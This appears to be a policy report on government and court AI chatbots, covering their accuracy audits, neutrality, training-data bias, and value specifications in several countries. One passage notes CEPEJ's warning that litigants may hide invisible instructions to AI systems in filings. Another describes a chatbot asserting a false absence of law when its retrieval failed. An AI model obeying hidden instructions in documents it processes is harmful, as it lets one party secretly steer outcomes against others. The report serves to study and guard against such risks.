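The court could still find out by having outsiders audit its transcripts. AVA was online in May 2026. The model costs about 11 cents for 20 questions under one set-up, and most of the expense is staff time. Runyon advises other courts to set aside about 30 per cent of one person's time for the documents and the checking, and the same again for technical work.

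Nevada's courts have a chatbot that helps people without a lawyer in family law and probate cases. In spring 2026, Keith Porcaro, a professor at Duke University's law school, and a class of students audited it for the state's Administrative Office of the Courts. They reported the results in *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026). They rated the answers in 1,462 real user sessions on a five-point scale. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that about 46 per cent were "helpful and actionable", meaning that the answer was correct and included a next step. One per cent were "harmful", meaning that the answer was wrong or misleading and could hurt someone who followed it.

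One per cent of 1,462 is about 15, and whether that is acceptable depends on what those 15 were about. In family law, they might concern domestic violence or child custody. The auditors recommended making the chatbot better at recognising dangerous situations and sending people to emergency services or child protection. Porcaro thinks nobody has yet found the right balance between the people helped and the few who are harmed, and says chatbots should be compared with other ways of giving the same help.

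A scale like Nevada's has a big advantage over a single accuracy figure because it separates useless answers from dangerous ones. If MyCity's reviewers had used it, they would have put the answers about tips in a different category from the refusals to name the mayor.

### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's chatbot answers questions about almost everything the government does, from childcare to passports and tax. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built a prototype in July 2023, began public trials in 2024 and launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK phone app on 14 May 2026. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), it retrieves the government's published guidance, uses a model from Anthropic and runs on Amazon's cloud. Britain doesn't own the model. Hersey (2025) objected to this during the pilot in *UK government's flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust*, because the government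 had presented its deal with Anthropic as part of a push for AI sovereignty, but the chatbot was based on American technology and hosted in Ireland.

GDS has also limited the chatbot to users who sign in to the app and opt in, and the app had 563,000 registered users at the launch (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*). In August 2026 GDS was still calling the chatbot experimental.

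GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of the published guidance. Many of the answers that failed were correct but incomplete. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* says the chatbot answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope in the pilots. If the 90 per cent refers only to questions that got an answer, then out of 100 questions within its scope, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 none.

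Each of these percentages has a different meaning:

| System | What the percentage counts | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MyCity, by the city's count | Accurate answers as a share of recorded prompts | Over 95% |
| MyCity, by the auditors' count | Accurate answers as a share of all questions asked | 84.8–92.7% |
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers that meet every standard of the official guidance | 90% |
| Nevada's chatbot | Answers that are correct and include a next step | 46% |

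Nevada's chatbot is the only one of the three that outsiders measured on a large number of real conversations, so these figures are not directly comparable. On the figures alone, MyCity looks the best and Nevada's looks the worst.

GDS also reports that its chatbot scores higher on questions about government than widely used consumer assistants. This weighs against the objection that a public chatbot may give people worse help than they can already get free. If GDS is right, a government can do better than the free chatbots on these questions without owning a model, by supplying good documents and testing for two years. But GDS did the scoring and used its own guidance as the standard, which favours a system that answers only from that guidance. Someone independent should repeat the comparison and include the government's helplines. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told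 The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", a remark quoted in Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. Checking that claim would require giving helpline staff the same questions and having the same experts mark both sets of answers.

### Which errors a better model removes

Like any retrieval-based system, these chatbots need up-to-date pages, a search that finds the right one, and a model that interprets it correctly and declines to answer when it should. A failure at any of these points can produce the same wrong answer, and a user cannot tell which one failed.

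The simplest cause of wrong answers is out-of-date pages, and a better model does little about them. In 2024 the magazine Entrepreneur asked MyCity's chatbot whether a business has to show the full price, including any credit card surcharge, before checkout. The chatbot said no, but a law requiring this had taken effect that February. Perhaps nobody had updated the page. An out-of-date page can't easily explain the chatbot's mistake about cash, since the law on cash was three years old when the chatbot launched.

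The cash answer more likely came from a failed search. A typical system turns the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, compares them and gives the model the few passages that match best. If the right passage ranks just below those, the model never receives it. The correct response is then "I don't know." MyCity's chatbot instead answered that the city had no regulations requiring businesses to accept cash, apparently because the model treated a missing passage as evidence that there was no such law.

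Searches of this kind can also be sensitive to wording. MyCity's auditors got no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but got a detailed one when they moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed answers. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity may be hardest on people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. Newer models reduce the problem a lot because they can rephrase a clumsy question, search several times and detect when the results don't fit.

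Better models also make things up less often. GDS credits its improvement from 76 to 90 per cent to its data scientists and to advances in the models. The law school that Alaska's chatbot invented and MyCity's wrong answers about tips came from models that are now several generations old, so they are poor evidence of what a chatbot built today would do.

When a chatbot refuses too many questions, that is partly the operator's choice. After the bad press in 2024, the city improved some answers, but it also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would take. This is an easy way to reduce wrong answers, and it may be one reason the chatbot could not name the mayor a year later. A more reliable model lets the operator relax the limits, but someone still has to decide to do so and measure the results.

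Incomplete answers are probably the hardest errors to eliminate. An answer can state the general rule correctly and cite the right page but omit the exception that applies to the person asking. Often the chatbot can't know that the exception matters, because the user hasn't mentioned the relevant fact and doesn't realise it is relevant. Porcaro describes users who arrive with messy, emotional and incomplete stories. A good clerk would ask them for more details, and GOV.UK Chat now does this when a question is ambiguous. Better models should improve at this, but asking for more details brings a chatbot closer to giving the legal advice that Alaska's courts rule out.

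Owning the model would have prevented few of these errors, because New York already controlled the pages, the instructions and the testing. If the city had held the weights, it would have avoided the rechecking that Alaska's developer expects to do as companies replace their models. But keeping a 2023 model to avoid that work would also have preserved the model's mistakes.

The US federal government's chatbot, America.gov, launched on 29 September 2026 with Google as technology partner and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). For now, it only provides information, answering questions about benefits, deadlines and eligibility. People can also upload documents. From 2027, the government plans to let them complete forms, applications and renewals through the chatbot. A person who gets a wrong answer about eligibility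 today can still find the right one before applying. Once the chatbot also handles applications, there may be no second source to correct the mistake before the person submits the form.

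## Can a model run by the state be neutral between the people who use it?

New York's chatbot told employers that they could take their workers' tips, an error that favoured the employers. Nobody intended that, and a correct answer would have removed the advantage. But even a chatbot that makes no mistakes can help one side more than the other, and if a court or agency runs it, the side that loses out will suspect that the state wants that result.

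Neutrality means something different in each of three relationships. Between opposing parties, a system is neutral if using it doesn't improve one side's chances at the other's expense. Between citizen and state, it is neutral if it tells people about their claims against the government as fully as about what they owe it. Between the judiciary and the executive, it is neutral if ministers cannot use it to influence how judges decide. A court's chatbot could treat landlords and tenants evenly and still run on a ministry's servers and follow the ministry's instructions.

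### A landlord and a tenant ask the same chatbot

Suppose an eviction court offers a chatbot. A company that rents out 400 flats asks it what a notice to a tenant in arrears must contain. The chatbot correctly answers that the notice must state the exact amount owed, and that a judge will dismiss the case if the amount is wrong. Later, one of the company's tenants receives such a notice, asks the same question and gets the same answer, word for word.

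The company read the answer before it sent the notice, so it checked the amount, and the tenant finds no mistake when she reads the answer afterwards. Plaintiffs decide when a case starts, so they can usually ask first, and information about errors is most useful to someone who can still correct them. The company can also use the answer for its other 399 flats.

People on opposite sides also tend to ask different questions. The company asks, "My tenant is two months behind. How do I evict her?" and gets a list of steps. The tenant asks, "I'm two months behind. Can they evict me?" and learns that they can, if they gave proper notice and a judge agrees. Both answers are accurate, but the company now knows what to do next and the tenant only knows that she will probably lose. She doesn't mention that her heating has been broken since November, because she doesn't know that in many places this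 would reduce the rent she owes or give her a defence.

To help her, the chatbot would have to ask about repairs or list the common defences. The company's lawyer might then complain that the court was coaching her. That complaint is weak if the company can read the same list, but such complaints are one reason courts prefer to say little.

A court can test for this by writing questions in pairs, one from each side of the same dispute, and comparing how often each side gets a usable next step. The overall score doesn't show it. Nevada's auditors rated about 46 per cent of answers "helpful and actionable", and an average of 46 could come from 60 per cent for the people who bring cases and 32 per cent for the people who answer them. (Those two numbers are invented.)

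Suppose the judge uses the same model to summarise the file, and the summary omits the heating, which the tenant mentioned on the ninth page of a handwritten letter. To the judge, the case appears to have no defence. The chatbot never raised the heating either, so the same weakness in the model has hurt the tenant twice. If the ruling then repeats phrases she remembers from the chatbot, she may well conclude that the court had decided before it heard her.

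If a judge reads a tenant's file with the same model that advised her, the court may appear partial even if the judge thought the case through alone. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, restates the rule that judges must be impartial and must also appear so to a reasonable observer. Courts have long published guides to eviction cases without being accused of prejudging them. But a guide is the same for every reader, and the judge doesn't use it to read the file. A private answer about the tenant's own arrears comes closer to an opinion on her case. This gives courts a reason, besides the risk of error, to limit their chatbots to legal information.

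The chatbot's records create another problem. If the tenant typed that she had spent the rent on a car repair, the court holds an admission that the landlord doesn't have. A judge who could search those records, or whose software could, would know something about one party that neither side had put in evidence. Keeping the two systems' records separate costs little if the court plans for it from the start.

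The Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) proposes a partial remedy in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). It asks courts to give all parties equal access to what an AI system produces, and says that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling the system helped with. In the eviction case, both sides would see the summary before the hearing, and the tenant could point out that it left out the heating. Brazil's rules are looser and let judges choose whether to mention that a model helped them write.

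### What old rulings teach a model

When a court adapts a model to its own case law, the model also picks up the mistakes and accidents in that case law. In another invented example, a court has made 1,000 eviction rulings. In 700 of them the tenant never came to court and lost automatically. In the other 300 the tenant came, and 120 of those tenants won. Tenants who appear win 40 per cent of the time, but tenants overall win only 12 per cent. A model trained on all the rulings without separating the two groups learns that tenants nearly always lose. If a chatbot passes this on, some tenants will stay at home and lose automatically, and their losses will be added to the training data for the next version.

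Frequent litigants influence the record in other ways. A company with hundreds of cases can settle the ones it expects to lose, so its weakest arguments rarely appear in a judgment. Its lawyers reuse the same wording, and the model learns that wording as the normal way to describe an eviction. Satterthwaite adds that wealthy repeat players can train their own tools on the large amounts of private settlement data they hold, and that sophisticated users could learn to manipulate the software courts use to sort cases.

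Some of that manipulation is cheating, such as the invisible instructions to an AI system that CEPEJ warns parties may hide in their documents. Some of it would be legal. If a court's model is open-weight, the company's lawyers can run 20 versions of a pleading through it and file the one it summarises most favourably. The tenant could in theory do the same, but a party with hundreds of cases to practise on benefits more from the openness that lets citizens inspect a public model.

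Training on old rulings also biases a model towards settled doctrine. If 200 rulings in its training data rejected an argument, the model will lean towards rejecting it, even if a higher court accepted it last month. Retrieval can supply the new ruling, as it can an amended statute, but no such ruling exists for an argument that has never won. In Satterthwaite's consultation, judges from common-law countries, where courts develop the law case by case, asked whether the law would stagnate. Judges from civil-law countries worried that AI would make them follow precedents that their system doesn't treat as binding.

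Judges also follow what earlier judges did, and in a routine case a litigant should want that. The strongest current models can construct an unfamiliar legal argument when asked, so the problem is what they produce by default. The tenant, unlike a lawyer, doesn't know to ask for such an argument, and a busy judge may not have time to.

### When the state is the other party

A benefits agency writes to tell a man that it overpaid him by €1,800. He asks the agency's chatbot how to pay it back, and the chatbot explains the instalment plan clearly and correctly but doesn't mention that he has 30 days to dispute the decision. If the agency calculated the sum wrongly, he will pay money he doesn't owe, and any reviewer would still mark the chatbot's answer as accurate.

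This example is also invented, but the usual tests wouldn't catch such a problem. Britain's GOV.UK Chat scores 90 per cent for accuracy, measured against the government's own guidance. If the guidance on repaying a debt omits the right to challenge the debt, an answer that omits that right still counts as accurate. The journalists and auditors who examined New York's chatbot checked whether it stated the rules for businesses correctly, not whether it would help a restaurant owner contest a fine.

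A better test would give the chatbot the same decision letter with each of two questions, "How do I appeal?" and "How do I pay this back?", and count the answers that mention the right to a review, the deadline and somewhere independent to get help. Nearly every system should pass on the first question, because the person asking already knows that an appeal is possible. The second matters more, because it may come from someone who doesn't know they can appeal. If 95 of 100 answers to the first question mentioned the deadline but only 20 of 100 answers to the second did, the chatbot would be favoring the agency, even if every answer was accurate.

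This can happen without any official intending it. The chatbot answers from pages the agency writes, and people in the debt department write the page about debts. Each appeal costs the agency money, while a missed appeal leaves no record. The rule against giving advice can make this worse. It lets the chatbot say "You can ask for a review within 30 days" but not "you should, because they often get this wrong." The share of reviews that people win is very relevant and counts as information, not advice, but an agency has little reason to put it in the chatbot's documents.

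Neutrality is harder when the agency and the courts disagree. If a tribunal has rejected the agency's reading of a rule and the agency is appealing, a chatbot that answers from agency guidance presents one party's argument as the law. The right reading to give while the law is unsettled depends on what values the chatbot should follow, but it should at least tell users that a tribunal has ruled against the agency.

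China's top court doesn't aim for neutrality between citizen and state. According to Sprick, the marketing for its Faxin model promises that it "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". Sprick also describes a question from the judicial examination, a source of questions for the LawBench test, which asks what does not belong to the "socialist rule of law". The right answer is "openness and fairness", but the official list has an item on fairness and justice in slightly different words, so the question mostly tests memory. The list also includes "serving the bigger picture". A model that scores well on such questions has learned that a judge should consider the state's wider goals, even in cases against the state.

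### Do models take on their makers' positions?

Recent studies suggest that models reflect their makers' views, at least on politics. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024, published in npj Artificial Intelligence in January 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked popular models to describe many political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then measured the moral judgements in the descriptions. This method avoids asking a model for its opinions, which developers train it to withhold. Judgements of the same people differed between models from different parts of the world, and within a single model when the language of the question changed.

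A difference between an American and a Chinese model could come from the company's choices, the government's rules or the text available in each language. In *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six studies published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the text. They found text that the Chinese state had coordinated in the public collections used for training. Training a model further on that text made it more favourable to the Chinese government, which shows cause and not only correlation. They also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

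The audits date from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field. Messing, a co-author, has since tested whether newer models can complete phrases from state media after seeing the first half, and they do so at substantially higher rates than the models in the paper. This means the newer models still retain state media material, though it doesn't prove that they are more easily swayed.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 118 million articles from state outlets, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC, in a large public collection of text used to train models. In the English part, outlets whose content the government controls supplied 39 per cent of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The share jumped late in that period, mostly because independent outlets blocked the software that collects web pages while the controlled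 outlets stayed available. All state media made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, so the effect on a model's general knowledge of the law is probably small. The share is far higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8 per cent for Uyghur and 7.8 per cent for Belarusian.

Their retrieval experiment is more relevant to courts. Li and colleagues asked models about territorial disputes while supplying articles from one country's state media, and the answers moved towards that country's claims, even though the models' weights hadn't changed. The shift was strongest when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Agency guidance isn't propaganda, so the comparison isn't exact, but a benefits agency that lets its chatbot answer only from its own guidance is using the same mechanism, for respectable reasons, and can expect the answers to move towards the agency's position.

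None of this research covers landlord and tenant law, and a model that flatters a president may still treat a rent dispute fairly. Systematic comparisons of how different regulations shape models are also scarce, according to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek. A court that adapts an open-weight model could collect its own evidence by copying the design of *Friend or Foe?* (2026). That study compares Google's Gemma 3 with three models built on the same foundations, one oriented towards Ukraine, one towards Russia and one from a Bulgarian institute, to see how far each moves from the original on contested political questions. A court could give its model the same disputes before and after training it on the court's rulings, and see whether tenants fared worse.

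### Companies and clerks steer people too

Supporters of public models can answer that nobody else is neutral either. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences in values even among American models, so a court that uses someone else's model is still choosing a set of values, with less say over them and probably less knowledge of them. The company that supplies the model also has its own interests. It may be a party to consumer or employment cases, and its customers may include landlords.

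Courts steered people before they had computers. More tenants will say that their landlord has not made repairs if the defence form has a box for it than if the form is a blank sheet headed "Your defence". One clerk mentions the legal aid office, while another who is about to finish for the day does not. If this is acceptable, it is hard to see why a chatbot should have to meet a standard of neutrality that no help desk has met.

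A court can test a model for bias by asking it the same pair of questions 1,000 times overnight and comparing the answers, which it can't do with 300 clerks. It can then correct a bias everywhere at once. But a model also leans the same way for everyone who asks, while clerks lean in different directions, so a tenant who gets a poor answer from one clerk on Monday may get a good one from another on Tuesday. A shared bias is tolerable if people can easily get a second opinion from a lawyer, a charity or a different company's model, and much less so if the state's system becomes the only way to file a claim.

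### Poland's system for choosing the judge

The best-documented fight over executive control of court software concerns a program much simpler than a language model. Since January 2018, Poland's System of Random Allocation of Cases (SLPS) has assigned cases to judges in the ordinary courts. The minister of justice, a politician, developed it and wrote the rules it follows. It had a good purpose, to stop court presidents from steering cases to friendly judges, but the people who had to trust the draw couldn't see how it worked.

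The Moje Państwo Foundation, a transparency group, asked for the algorithm in 2017, during testing. The ministry refused, and a Warsaw court upheld the refusal in 2018. Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* reports that, while the case went on, the state's audit office found that the project had not achieved random and even allocation by the end of the audit. Some judges also complained of getting a disproportionately large number of cases, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Access to government algorithms in Poland*.

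Poland's Supreme Administrative Court reversed the 2018 ruling in April 2021. It held that the steps for choosing a judge are public information, even when a computer carries them out. The Ministry of Justice then released 46 pages of text and diagrams. It has kept the description up to date, and its *Dokumentacja analytyczna* (2025) covers a version that went into use in June 2025. The judges did not decide whether the source code was also public. Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that a court in a separate case refused to release the code on security grounds.

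The code alone wouldn't have settled the matter. In Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021), the engineer Jan Żankowski explains that outsiders also need the inputs, such as the list of judges and the share of cases each should get, and the source of the randomness. Otherwise someone could repeat an honest draw until it picked the judge they wanted. With ten judges in the draw, seven attempts give a better than even chance of getting a particular one (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 per cent). Żankowski suggests taking the random numbers from a public event, such as that day's lottery, so that anyone could repeat the draw and get the same judge. Żankowski was also troubled by a setting labelled "Exclude from the draw", because the document did not say who controlled it.

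Later disputes have concerned those points. Poland's administrative courts (2026) have had to consider a November 2025 request to identify the operators who entered the data for the draw in one appeal in Zamość. A Warsaw court has also asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about SLPS, after court administrators took a judge off her cases and the system drew a replacement. Its question, set out in EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025), is whether the replacement is an independent tribunal established by law if a minister built the system and nobody can verify how it works. Satterthwaite notes a further concern in the case, that a single draw gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others.

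Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the EU court, said in an opinion of 19 March 2026 that he would allow software to allocate cases at random if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and interference. He would not allow a court body to take cases away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* points out that this places the fault in the human decision before the draw and doesn't directly answer the question of the code's secrecy. The opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to give its judgment.

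Four years of litigation produced a description of a lottery for assigning judges. An outsider can check whether a lottery works correctly, because each judge should be drawn as often as the rules provide, but no such standard exists for a summary of a case file. A minister who wanted to influence the summaries could have the model instructed to give more weight to the public interest, and few readers would object to the wording.

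### Who should control a court's AI?

International bodies mostly agree that judges should decide how courts use AI. Satterthwaite recommends that judges choose whether to use it and which tools to use, and warns that governments seeking to capture a judiciary are likely to target its software. She also urges states to invest in national legal language models, so she does not object to public models as such. Legal Tech Monitor's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026) reports that the risks listed in guidelines from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, include private companies that control judicial tools putting profit before fairness, and legislatures pressing courts to adopt AI without proper safeguards.

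The CEPEJ guidelines are unclear about who should control the courts' technology. One paragraph puts judicial data and technology under the exclusive control of the judiciary. Another accepts infrastructure controlled by "governmental entities". The summary gives control to whichever public authority provides the courts' IT, which in many countries is the justice ministry. The German GSJ, a model backed by justice ministries, would satisfy the second and third versions but might fail the first. The guidelines are not binding, but both a ministry that wants to keep its servers and a judge who wants those servers moved can quote them.

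Money may matter more than the wording, because a right to choose the model is worth little to judges who have to ask a minister to pay for it. The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ), which represents the bodies that protect judges' independence, described the problem in its contribution to the European Commission's 2026 rule-of-law report. Its members complain that the executive holds the budget for digitalisation, so judges have little part in designing the systems or storing the data. They also fear that governments could gain access to judicial data, and several countries have proposed moving servers out of the judiciary. In Portugal, the vice-president of the judges' council called it "constitutionally illegitimate" for the government to dominate the courts' computer system through an institute under the justice ministry.

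Judicial control doesn't solve everything either. China's Faxin belongs to the Supreme People's Court, so judges are formally in charge of it, but senior judges can use software to supervise junior ones. Satterthwaite asks for protection of the individual judge as well as the judiciary, and cites China's monitoring tools as a threat to both. CEPEJ says judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and should never have to justify departing from one. The second protection matters more, because China's top court also lets judges opt out, yet judges in Jiangsu still get automatic warnings about unusual sentences.

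## Whose values should a public model follow?

A public model's specification has to include more than "follow the law". That instruction rules out inventing statutes, or favouring landlords because a minister likes them. It doesn't cover cases where the law is unclear, where an agency's policy conflicts with tribunal decisions, or where the person asking and the institution running the model want different things. If the specification doesn't address these cases, the model's answers will depend on its training data and the documents it retrieves.

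### One question, four answers

Suppose a country pays €90 a week to anyone who cares for a relative for at least 35 hours a week, and the statute doesn't define care. The agency counts only hours of active help. Two tribunals have ruled that hours when the carer must be in the house, ready to help, also count. Those rulings bind the agency only in those two cases, and no higher court has considered the question.

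A woman whose father has dementia asks the agency's chatbot whether she qualifies. She helps him for 24 hours a week and has to be at home for another 20 because he wanders at night. The agency counts only the 24 hours of help, which leaves her 11 hours short. The tribunals count all 44, so under their reading she qualifies. Here is what the chatbot might answer under four different specifications.

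| Specification | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| State the agency's view | "You need 35 hours of care a week. Hours when you are only present do not count. With 24 hours, you do not qualify." |
| State the dispute | "You need 35 hours of care a week. The agency counts only active help, which leaves you short. Two tribunals have also counted hours when the carer must be on hand, which would put you over. No higher court has settled this." |
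| Predict the outcome | "The agency will probably refuse your claim. If you appeal, you will probably win, because both tribunals that have decided this question ruled for the carer." |
| Help the claimant | "Apply now. Keep a diary of the nights, with the times he gets up and what you do. The agency will probably refuse, so appeal within 30 days and cite the two tribunal rulings." |

The agency could defend any of these as following the law, including the one that leaves out the tribunals, because its reading of the law stands until a higher court rejects it.

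If the chatbot gives only the agency's view, the agency saves money, and carers who would have lost an appeal are spared the effort. That answer is also the easiest to check, and everyone gets the same one. But the woman may never apply, in which case she has no refusal to appeal against.

How much money is at stake depends on how many people go on to appeal. Say 1,000 carers in her position ask in a year, and 50 of them claim and appeal after hearing the agency's view, 250 after hearing about the dispute and 600 after getting help. If 70 per cent of appeals succeed, then 35, 175 or 420 carers receive €4,680 a year each, which costs the agency about €164,000, €819,000 or €1.97 million. (I.e. one sentence in the chatbot's instructions is worth up to €1.8 million a year on these invented figures, and no parliament has voted on it.)

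An account of the legal dispute mainly helps people who know how to act on it, such as a carer supported by a union or an advice centre. Someone who is exhausted may read "no higher court has settled this" and give up.

A prediction is more useful to her, but two rulings are weak evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating probability from very few results, gives a third win a probability of (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75 per cent, assuming the third case resembles the first two. A forecast of defeat can also cause the defeat if it leads tenants to stay away from court. And a tribunal that ran the chatbot would be forecasting its own ruling. Alaska's courts and the drafters of India's regulations rule such predictions out, but China's top court lists AI-assisted litigation prediction among the services its courts should develop.

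A user gains most when the chatbot is on their side. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, a court-run chatbot couldn't take a user's side without coaching one party against the other, or coaching both. This objection is weaker for benefit claims, where the only opponent is an agency whose job is to pay the people who are entitled. But an agency has a conflict of interest when it writes the instructions for a chatbot that advises people on their claims against it, and a charity would probably do this better.

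An agency's own chatbot should probably state the dispute, then give the appeal deadline and the address of somewhere that offers free help. All of that is information, not advice, and it should give the woman a good part of what she would gain from a chatbot on her side. Instructing the chatbot to do this isn't enough, however. If it retrieves only the agency's guidance, it has no record of the tribunal rulings and can't report a dispute. A chatbot's behavior is specified in several places, and the June 2026 draft of a US purchasing clause listed most of them. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft named the selection of training data, fine-tuning, retrieval sources and system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) as ways to introduce ideological content.

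### China's values and its tests

China has gone furthest in writing values down. In its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which are still valid, the Supreme People's Court calls for "infusing the Core Socialist Values into the whole process" of developing and using judicial AI. The official list has twelve values, including harmony, equality, justice, the rule of law and patriotism. The list alone is little help to a developer, because harmony might favour a settlement in a case where justice favours a ruling.

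Regulators have made the values testable by listing what violates them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard for services offered to the public, lists 31 safety risks. Eight fall under socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, harming the national image, obscenity, and "false and harmful information". Discrimination has a separate list. The standard would apply more clearly to the public version of Faxin that China's top court has planned than to the version for judges.

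To test a model, the developer puts together at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of those eight risks. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31. The regulator also wants developers to check for excessive caution with at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and beliefs. ModelBest, which helped build Faxin, and iFlytek, which built Shanghai's 206 system, both helped draft the standard. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the competition between Chinese developers.

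Universities have added their own tests, and Sprick describes two. FLAMES, from Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also covers whether models disobey social norms. ShieldLM, a Tsinghua University system, uses almost 15,000 queries on sensitive topics such as politics and religion.

None of this settles the carer's question. An answer that mentions two tribunal rulings against an agency does not appear to contain any of the 31 risks, but a developer who has to pass such a test has some reason to steer a model away from any criticism of state bodies.

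A Chinese court would look to a higher court for guidance. Only the Supreme People's Court may issue judicial interpretations, which lower courts apply, and it issued 15 in 2025. Judges can also consult the internal Legal Answers Net, which had recorded over 890,000 responses, most of them not public, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026). This guidance is an efficient way to give carers in Harbin and Guangzhou the same answer, but the model may follow a reading of the law from a document that neither the carer nor her lawyer can look up.

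The court is more open about how the values apply to ordinary disputes. The Supreme People's Court Monitor notes a fourth group of published civil cases meant to embody those values, including one about sexual harassment at work. A lawyer can at least read those cases and argue that her own case is different.

### The American order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, includes a duty to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, means that models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order covers executive agencies,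 not courts, but it matters for public benefits because, according to Lawfare, federal agencies already use language models in delivering them.

Truth-seeking gives a fairly clear result in the carer's case. Two tribunals contradict the agency, so the chatbot should tell her that the answer is uncertain. A future government of another party would have little reason to change a specification that has the chatbot state the dispute.

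The neutrality principle is much more contentious. Some of the complaints behind it are fair, such as the one about an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But a government takes a side when it defines neutrality partly by calling its opponents' ideas dogma. Trump's order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI. A nervous supplier might train its model to avoid those concepts, though someone who asks an agency's chatbot about a discrimination complaint may need one of them explained.

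The wording has softened at each step towards an actual contract. In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't bar any particular model and mainly requires vendors to hand over information.

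The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then wrote a standard clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that after more than 75 comments the term "unbiased AI principles" mostly disappeared, as did the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accurate, objective answers, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains. But the government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and suspend a model at any time.

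The order is still in force. The Department of Energy (2026) added the guidance to its purchasing rules in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates.

An agency has more freedom with a model it builds than with one it buys, because the budget office's requirements apply automatically only to models that agencies procure. An agency decides for itself whether to apply them to a model it has developed. If it does, the budget office expects it to document the model's training, evaluations, controls and handling of user feedback.

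### India's constitutional principles

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* require AI in courts to be consistent with the constitution and with natural justice, the basic rules of a fair hearing. They bar courts from deploying any system that adds to bias on grounds including religion, caste, sex, disability, language and economic status. They also call for "special care" to protect vulnerable groups, including people with disabilities and people from poor communities.

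A generous reading of special care would favour helping the carer. But the same drafters limit chatbots to court services and procedural requirements, so a tribunal's chatbot could tell her how to appeal but perhaps not whether night hours count. Constitutional principles are harder for a passing government to bend than a president's list of dogmas, but they are so general that whoever writes the chatbot's instructions and picks its documents makes the real choice.

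| Text | Covers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's judicial AI opinions | AI in Chinese courts | Valid since December 2022, as guidance |
| China's safety standard | Generative AI services for the public | In effect since 1 November 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14319 | Models that federal agencies buy | In force since July 2025 |
| US budget-office guidance | The same, with agency-built models optional | In force; expires in December 2027 unless extended |
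| GSA contract clause | New contracts for language models | In effect since 19 October 2026; formal rulemaking to follow |
| India's court regulations | Courts and tribunals | Draft |

For the GSA clause, the table follows the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### Who should write the specification?

An agency is the natural author of the specification because it knows the rule and will run the chatbot. But it is also the carer's opponent, and in the example it saves up to €1.8 million a year by leaving out the tribunals. A ministry or a president has an electoral mandate that the agency's staff lack, but can change the specification overnight. The next president could keep the American order's structure and name a different dogma.

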